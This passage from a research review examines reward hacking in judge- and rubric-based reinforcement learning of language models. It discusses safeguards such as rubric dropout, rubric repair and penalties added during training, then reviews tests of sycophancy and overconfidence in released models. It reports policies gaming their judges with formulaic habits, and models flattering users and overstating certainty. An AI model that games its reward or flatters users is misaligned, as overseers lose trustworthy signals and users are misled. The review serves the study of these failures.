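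Dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favours on average. Before GRPO's scaling, it multiplies each answer's expected advantage by 1 − f, where f is the share of criteria dropped. It also adds noise, with a variance of

f(1 − f) × sum over criteria of (w × δ)²

where w is the criterion's weight and δ is how far the answer's result on that criterion lies from the group's average. Take two answers that are each ten points ahead of their group, with f at 0.5. One owes its lead to a single criterion and the other is one point ahead on each of ten. Both have an expected lead of five points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and about 1.6 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion becomes an unreliable source of reward, while a broadly better answer is still rewarded at nearly every step. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established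 it as the mechanism.

One study trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

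The next table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, in percent.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

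The science gains at 8 billion parameters are large, but the medical gains are doubtful because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated one run, the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout, which had produced the largest medical gain in the table. The repeat averaged 23.1, about the same as the policy without dropout.

Even in science, dropout only slowed the decline. The 8-billion-parameter policy still lost 18.0 points from its peak with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. But dropout adds no judge calls, and in most runs the policy's score on the full training rubrics stayed within about a point of the baseline's. In medicine, 60% dropout was too much, and the gold score fell to 27.7, slightly below that of the run without dropout.

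Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. One medical rubric has three criteria that require roughly the same statement about an upper age limit. If each is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped together in only one step out of eight. A variant, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons reported, though the 2.8-point gain uses the weaker of the two medical runs.

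Moonshot uses several rubrics to score Kimi K2.5's answers, which could have a similar effect if the rubric for a given kind of prompt changes between steps. If every cover letter is scored with the same rubric, a trick that works on that rubric is rewarded every time. Rubrics that share a criterion have the same weakness as near-duplicate criteria. If all of them favour direct answers, for example, sounding sure is rewarded whichever rubric is used. The dropout results support varying the criteria, but they don't come from a test of K2.5's setup.

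Neither method would do much to correct an error that affects all the judge's verdicts. If a confident tone makes the judge slightly more lenient on every criterion, the advantage spreads across the whole rubric, and dropout treats it like a real improvement.

### A short phase of preference-based reward

DeepSeek limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 steps of training for DeepSeek-R1. The dropout experiment gives some support to stopping early, because the best gold scores were about the same with and without dropout. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy without dropout reached 67.5% at its best checkpoint, ten points above the later average of the policy with 50% dropout. A developer who knew when to stop would have gained more from stopping than from dropout. (A best checkpoint is partly a lucky one, so the real difference is probably smaller.)

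It is hard to know when to stop training, because only the gold judge showed the peaks, which came near step 200 in science and step 240 in medicine. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against scalar reward models for 200 steps of 512 answers each, or about 102,000 answers. By then, scores on outside benchmarks had already fallen well below their peaks. DeepSeek's last phase probably covered about twice as many answers, though rules scored some of them. The experiment gives no reason to treat DeepSeek's 400 steps as safe, but it also doesn't show that they were too many, because DeepSeek's policy was much larger and its judge was different.

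### Repairing rubrics before training

A developer can look for gaps in a rubric before a policy finds them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one language model to attack each rubric and another to repair it. The attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but does the task badly, and a separate quality judge must confirm the defect. The repairer then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

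In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric gives the answer full marks because it checks only the name of the capital. The repaired rubric also checks the claim about location, so the answer no longer gets full marks.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average over nine test sets, and the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. Most of the improvement depended on having a confirmed bad answer. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, the average fell to 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat prompts, accuracy then dropped to 69.1%, from 74.7% before any repair. The researchers suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalise valid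 answers.

The training results matter more than accuracy on fixed pairs. The researchers trained three small Qwen policies with rubrics for 2,000 user queries, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen3-4B's style-corrected Arena-Hard score was 72.0 before training, 72.5 after training with direct rubrics and 75.6 after training with repaired ones. GPT-4.1 graded these tests. A gain that remains after the style correction is less likely to come from padding or formatting, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this only "indirect evidence" about reward hacking. They don't show that repaired rubrics reduce the divergence between a training judge's scores and a gold judge's.

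This attacker, like the one in *ImpossibleRubrics*, gets far fewer tries than a policy in training, and the quality judge can confirm only the defects it recognises.

### Judges that change with the policy

Even an accurate rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. *RARE* (2026) tracked the share of its initial criteria on which all eight answers to a prompt had received full marks at least once. That share grew throughout training, and faster later on. A criterion that every answer meets has no effect on the update, so the judge's mistakes can influence it more.

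*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent, deals with this by writing a new rubric for each set of answers. One model, the generator, reads the prompt and the policy's current answers and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria. A second model, the verifier, applies them and never changes. Training alternates between the generator and the policy. Part of the generator's reward for each criterion is

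p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of the answers that meet the criterion. This is 0.25 when half of them do and zero when all or none do, so the generator learns to write criteria that separate the answers.

On its own, that reward would be dangerous, because a criterion can earn it without measuring quality. If half of the answers open with a compliment, the criteria "opens with a compliment" and "doesn't open with a compliment" both earn the full 0.25. The researchers therefore add a second part, which requires the criteria to rank answers the generator hasn't seen in their known order of quality.

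With 8-billion-parameter models, this arrangement produced better open-ended answers than training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model or with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. The paper also reports that a generator updated alongside the policy gave better supervision than an outdated one. Tencent now uses a model trained this way for AI answers in WeChat's search, after tests in which users searched more and spent more time. A policy could raise these commercial measures by pleasing people without informing them better.

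Moonshot wrote Kimi K2's rubrics in advance and trains the critic that applies them, whereas DynamicRubric changes the criteria and leaves the verifier alone. K2's critic could learn to stop misapplying a rule, which DynamicRubric's verifier can't, but DynamicRubric can add criteria for differences between answers that no existing rule mentions. K2's critic gets its outside correction from problems with checkable answers, while DynamicRubric's generator learns from ranked answers, which are closer to the open-ended tasks it has to score. The DynamicRubric experiment is good evidence for keeping an evaluator up to date, but it gives little support to Moonshot's more specific hope that training on mathematics will improve a critic's judgment of essays.

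In their dropout work, Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried an existing method that gives more weight to the criteria on which the current answers differ most, the same property that DynamicRubric's generator is designed to find. The gold score averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% under ordinary weights, and the training judge gave more false credit. This was one run and the difference is small, but it suggests that criteria that separate the answers don't always measure quality. DynamicRubric's ranked answers are meant to supply that missing information about quality.

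Updating a rubric takes more compute than dropping parts of it. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a related method, needs about 80 judge calls for 32 answers, compared with 32 calls for a fixed rubric.

### Penalties added as exploits appear

The safeguard with the strongest evidence in this group is a list of penalties that grows during training. Baldo and colleagues keep a scalar reward model as the main source of reward. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty to the list each time. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list, and the reward becomes

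reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties the answer triggers)

A penalty leaves the list once no sampled answer triggers it. All of this runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was trained on two tasks, holding counselling conversations and writing short stories. The outside measures were MindEval, which scores simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench, which scores creative writing from 0 to 100.

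| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties slowed the decline and also raised the best score, so stopping training early wouldn't have achieved the same result. GLM 5.2 also graded both benchmarks, which might have raised the scores of answers that avoid the habits it had penalised. For counselling, the researchers had Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash grade the same conversations, and both sets of grades showed an advantage at least as large. They report no such check for the stories.

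The exploits were strange and easy to see. With the reward model alone, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay". The habits also spread to the reasoning the model wrote before answering, even though the reward model never scored that reasoning. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum used as the source of the story prompts rose from 1% to 59%. DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model also scored only the final summary, so it may have influenced the unscored reasoning too.

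### Whether patching can keep up

A rule against one exploit doesn't stop the policy from finding others. The clearest demonstration comes from the same counselling experiment, in which Baldo and colleagues paired answers that showed the exploits with good answers that triggered no penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the reward model's 30,000 training examples, retrained it, and trained a new policy against it. The new policy's reward score rose, while its benchmark score rose and then fell as before, and its exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the usual test, at 78.5% and 78.6%.

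This is discouraging for MiniMax, which recalibrated its judge during training. It also fits the warning in *Reward Bias Substitution* about correcting one bias at a time. Showing the judge more of the conversation didn't help much either. The counselling policy had to continue its own conversations for several turns, so that the reward model's input would include the policy's repeated openings, but the benchmark score still declined.

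Penalties can also discourage good behaviour. Two of the 20 penalties in the counselling run concern hedging. One penalises remarks such as "tell me if this misses the mark" because they make a reply less direct and confident, but a counsellor who is unsure of an interpretation should say something like that. The developers of Kimi K2 acknowledged the same side effect in rules they wrote themselves. In the counselling run, a language model produced a rule with that effect without being asked to favour confidence. Part of the problem is that the judge checks one reply at a time. Beginning a reply with "Okay" is irritating only when it happens often, but penalising it in each reply pushes the habit towards zero.

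Supporters of patching could argue that an endless supply of exploits doesn't matter if developers catch each one before it does much harm. Software companies already work this way. The results above partly support this argument. In both tasks, with a check every five steps, the drop from the best checkpoint to the last was less than 40% as large as it was without penalties. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, planted biases usually took many steps to spread, which would leave time for several checks.

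But new exploits kept appearing, and the model was still adding penalties at step 187 of 200 in counselling and at step 180 in story writing. Some old exploits also returned. A penalty for excessive length in stories was dropped from the list and had to be restored 20 steps later. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, a system that revises rubrics during training and keeps a searchable record of earlier failures and repairs. It scored 36.0 on HealthBench, against 33.0 for the best competing method, but that gain doesn't show how many exploits it prevented.

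Both tasks were also narrow, whereas Qwen3's general-domain stage covers more than 20 tasks. Suppose an exploit appears in every answer to one of 20 equally common tasks, and the reviewing model reads answers to 16 prompts and needs to see the pattern on at least two of them, as in the counselling experiment. It would have about a 19% chance of finding the exploit at each check, and would need five or six checks on average. Detection would be slower but probably still tolerable, and a developer could speed it up by sampling more prompts.

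Recognizing exploits is the greater difficulty. GLM 5.2's instructions mentioned padding, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical exploits, and most of the exploits it found were of these kinds. None of the 20 counselling penalties is about a factual error. If a policy learned to state guesses as facts, its replies would look normal, and a reviewer without the right answers might well prefer them. Quick patching seems workable for habits of style, but these experiments give little reason to expect that anyone would notice false confidence or missing facts in time to patch them.

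### The evidence for each safeguard

| Safeguard | Who reports using it | Best evidence above | Exploit it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons before the score | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4 | Mixed results on empty answers, in combination with votes; better writing when experts' reasons trained the judge | Text that supplies the judge with good reasons for a wrong score |
| Voting | DeepSeek-V3 | A fifth fewer errors on RewardBench | Any preference that the judge has every time |
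| Reference answers | Qwen3, Qwen3-VL, MiniMax-M1 | Visible targets raised false credit in the audit by Yu and colleagues | Incomplete answers that the judge fills in from the reference |
| Checks by program | Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 | Less false credit in the same audit | Everything that a program can't check |
| Rules against named exploits | Kimi K2, Rubicon-preview, Qwen3-VL | Artefacts returned when the Llama 4 Maverick team removed its rules | Variants of the exploit and unnamed ones |
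| Several rubrics | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 | Indirect: Rubric Dropout slowed the decline in science, with doubtful gains in medicine | Features that make the judge lenient on every criterion |
| Judge updated during training | Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4, MiniMax-M1 | DynamicRubric's updated generator beat an outdated one; a policy exploited a retrained reward model in new ways | Errors that the update data don't cover |
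| Short preference-reward phase | DeepSeek-R1 | Gold scores peaked early and then fell in several experiments; none tested DeepSeek's schedule | Exploits learned before the stop |
| Rubrics repaired by attack | None of the developers above | RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, without a test of exploitation itself | Defects that the attacker or quality judge misses |
| Penalties added during training | None of the developers above in this form | Higher peaks and a smaller decline in both tasks of Baldo and colleagues | Exploits that look like good answers |

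## What the released models' behaviour can show

Outsiders can also study the large models themselves by prompting the released versions. A model that learned to exploit its reward model during training could show flattery, padding, self-praise or unwarranted confidence in its answers. Tests can measure how common these traits are, but explaining where they came from is much harder.

The absence of a habit in a released model does not show whether training ever rewarded that habit. Moonshot penalised self-praise while training K2, so if the released model never praises its own answers, the critic may never have rewarded self-praise, or the penalty may have stopped an exploit that had already begun. Padding is harder to measure because another judge must decide whether a shorter answer would have served the user as well. Agreement with users and stated confidence are easier to measure, and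 outside researchers have tested both in models from these developers.

### Model graders and human voters on Kimi K2

On Arena-Hard v2.0, which a language model grades, K2 came first in creative writing (85.0%) and second on hard prompts (54.5%). It came fifth overall in July 2025 on LMSYS Arena (also called LMArena), where people vote. The difference may not be a reliable measure of how far the model grader overrates K2.

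The two results don't conflict. Bai and colleagues compared only seven models on Arena-Hard, all without extended reasoning. The public ranking covered many more models, including reasoning models, and its voters asked whatever they liked. A model could easily come first or second in the smaller comparison and fifth in the larger one even if no grader overrated it.

A more useful comparison would have people and the model grader judge the same pairs of answers. If the grader preferred K2's answer in 85% of pairs and people preferred it in 65%, the grader would be overrating K2 by 20 percentage points relative to those people. That wouldn't prove exploitation during training, since K2 could have picked up the overrated style from its fine-tuning data. Close agreement wouldn't rule out exploitation either, because people may like some of the same superficial features as the grader.

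Moonshot also compared K2 with three rivals on Chinese queries from real users, and keeps the prompts private to prevent overfitting. K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o-latest, 64.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 59.6% with DeepSeek-V3-0324, and lost about 17% to each. Moonshot doesn't say whether people or a model picked the winners, so these figures can't be used to check Arena-Hard against human judgement. The LMArena votes are more than a year old and can't be applied to K2.5 or K3, which Moonshot trained differently.

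### Agreement with users

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter users and affirm what they already believe. The Korea Times (2025) reports on a study, not yet peer-reviewed at the time, that gave models posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. DeepSeek-V3 sided with the poster in 76% of cases, the second-highest rate in a range from 18% (Google's Gemini-1.5) to 79%. Asianet Newsable's *Are ChatGPT, Gemini and other AI chatbots too eager to please you?* reports, apparently on the same study, that DeepSeek-V3 affirmed users' actions 55% more than humans did, compared with an average of 47% more across all 11 models.

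Most of DeepSeek-V3's excess over humans is therefore shared by models from seven developers. The shared part could come from a flaw common to many developers' judges, from similar pretraining text or from similar fine-tuning data, but not from a flaw found only in DeepSeek's judges.

A later DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, did much worse on Spiral-Bench, a test by the researcher Sam Paech. Each model holds 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns with a trusting, suggestible user, played by Kimi K2. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the test gives each model a safety score from 0 to 100 that takes account of flattery, support for delusions, wild claims about consciousness and dangerous advice. The article reports that DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86.

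R1-0528 is an update of DeepSeek-R1, and a policy exploited R1's helpfulness judge. But nobody has shown that this judge rewarded agreement, or that the update used the same judge. The low score therefore justifies only further investigation.

Evidence on flattery by Kimi K2 is mostly anecdotal. *Kimi K2 personal review part 1* is an account by a user who tried the model after reading a reply in which it recommended clinical help instead of offering validation. The user then complained that it hallucinated. Moonshot's published rubrics discourage flattery and have no criterion for truth, so it wouldn't be surprising if K2 rarely flattered users but did hallucinate. However, one user's experience over a few days can't establish this.

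Rankings of models by sycophancy can change with the benchmark and with small details of the prompt. SycEval measures whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, while ELEPHANT measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. A Gemini model was the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that moving an instruction about output format changed how often models gave in on SycEval, and that such a detail can change which model looks worse. The models still gave in at every strength of objection, so the behaviour itself is real. Using models as graders adds further error. In *PersistBench* (2026), the grader agreed with people on 78% of 50 answers about whether the answer was unacceptably sycophantic.

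### Stated confidence

Moonshot warned that its rubrics might make K2 overstate its certainty. Two outside tests that include a Kimi K2 model both have serious problems, although their headline figures seem to confirm the warning.

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, asked four models 6,000 questions each and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated

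calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

K2's average confidence was 95.7% and its accuracy was 23.3%, which gave a calibration error of 0.726. The next worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a calibration error of 0.272.

K2's accuracy figure is hard to believe. On HellaSwag, where a model picks one of four endings for a passage, K2 scored 6.6%, though random guessing would score about 25%. It scored 39.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which Moonshot reports 89.5%. A fault in how the researchers extracted or marked K2's answers is much more likely than K2 getting so many questions wrong. If Moonshot's figure is right, K2's average confidence of 95.4% on MMLU was about 6 points too high, not 56. Ghosh and Panday suggest that K2's training rewarded confident answers regardless of correctness, but they didn't test this.

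*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. All of them were settled after the models' training data ended. Each model gave an answer and the probability it assigned to "yes".

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Published calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy (points) | Wrong when more than 90% confident (%) |
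|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3 | 0.120 | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3 | 0.284 | 9.4 | 14.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1 | 0.298 | 12.3 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3 | 0.395 | 14.8 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7 | 0.297 | 16.0 | 32.4 |

The published calibration errors are probably too high for every model except Claude. GPT-5.2 gave a number above 50 on all but one question. It seems to have reported confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes", so a confident "no" counted as a confident "yes". Treating its numbers as probabilities of "yes" gives an accuracy of about 41%, far below its actual 65.3%. K2's numbers have the same problem to a lesser degree, since the same treatment gives about 51% instead of 67.1%.

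The last two columns are safer because they treat 5% and 95% as equally confident and check the stated answer. By these measures, K2 was clearly overconfident, but about as much as GPT-5.2 and Qwen3, and with 300 questions the order of those three could be chance. Moonshot's rubrics had no part in training Qwen3 or GPT-5.2, so other things can cause overconfidence of this size. One candidate is reinforcement learning in general, since calibration can get worse after it, according to work cited in *Position* (2026). Another is task difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were underconfident on the easiest level of one task, with 80.5% stated confidence and 92.0% accuracy, and that overconfidence increased as the task became harder.

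K2 is also labelled a reasoning model in both tests, so the version tested may be later than the one released in July 2025. Both tests also use confidence figures that the model is prompted to give, whereas Moonshot's warning concerns ordinary prose. A model that gives its confidence as 60% when prompted could still leave every caveat out of its ordinary advice.

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, could provide better evidence because it counts wrong answers separately from refusals. K2 answered 31.0% correctly, the best result among the open models that Moonshot compared. Moonshot doesn't report how many of the remaining questions K2 got wrong and how many it declined, which would reveal overclaiming. K2's base model, the version before fine-tuning, answered 35.3% correctly with five worked examples in the prompt. The final model's lower score could mean that it forgot some facts,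 did worse because of the different prompt, or declined more questions, which would be the opposite of overclaiming.

### Where a trait comes from

A model can learn flattery and unwarranted certainty from pretraining text, which contains plenty of both, and from fine-tuning answers. The people who label preference data may also favour these traits, in which case a reward model that copied their choices perfectly would still reward flattery and unwarranted certainty. Exploitation is the cause only if the policy learned the trait from a reward model that scored it higher than the labellers would have.

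In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through three small open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They ran SycEval, ELEPHANT and a test of whether the model adopts the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers on ELEPHANT and the opinion test. On the opinion test, 50% is neutral.

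| Test and model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

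SmolLM3's ELEPHANT score rose by 33 points from the base to the final version, and the whole rise was in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Without the intermediate checkpoints, someone might wrongly attribute the rise to preference training. Across all three tests and models, the fine-tuned checkpoint had at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's sycophancy score.

This is strong evidence against assuming that preferences cause sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the judges used to train large models. The preference stage in these models learned from fixed pairs of answers. No judge scored new answers as the policy changed, so the policy couldn't search for a judge's errors. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in its final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers label the rewards in that stage verifiable and didn't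 trace the rise to any particular one. The example shows that reinforcement learning can add a good deal of sycophancy, but not that a judge's mistake was responsible.

Fine-tuning data can also carry the influence of earlier judges. Yang, Zehr and colleagues note that frontier models, which had been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data for their three models. The same could be true of K2, since earlier Moonshot models wrote some of its fine-tuning answers. A trait that K2 had before reinforcement learning could still come from a judge's error in another model's training.

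### Which comparisons outsiders can make

Testing the weights from just before and just after the general-domain stage would show how much of a trait that stage added, and testing the judge would show whether it overrates the trait. Developers have released only some of what is needed for these tests.

| Material | What it helps to show | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base and final weights | The effect of all later training together | Both public | Final weights public, but not the base of the 235B model | Both public |
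| Weights just before the general stage | The effect of that stage | No release reported | Benchmark scores for Qwen3-32B, no release of weights reported | No release reported |
| The judge | Whether it overrates the trait | Final K2 can stand in for the critic; five rubrics printed | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct public, without its judging prompt; no release of the scalar reward model reported | Final V3 can stand in for the voting judge, without its constitution; no release of the reward model reported |

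The base and final weights of K2 could therefore show only the combined effect of several stages, as SmolLM3's would have. Qwen's scores for Qwen3-32B come from the right points in training, but they cover benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AIME, not sycophancy or calibration. For DeepSeek-V4, the most informative weights would be those of the specialist models trained on the judge's scores, before DeepSeek merged them. *DeepSeek-V4* announces public checkpoints for the series but does not mention the specialists.

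K2's judge is the easiest to examine. A researcher could have the released K2 compare candid answers with overconfident ones under the published rubrics, and ask experts to judge the same pairs. If K2 rated the overconfident answers higher and the experts didn't, this would be the kind of error Moonshot predicted. However, the released K2 only approximates the critic that ranked answers during training.

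Even that result would not show whether the error changed K2's answers. Finding out would require running the general-domain stage twice from the same checkpoint, once with the original judge and once with the error corrected, and comparing the two models. Only K2's developer has both the checkpoint and the training data to do this.
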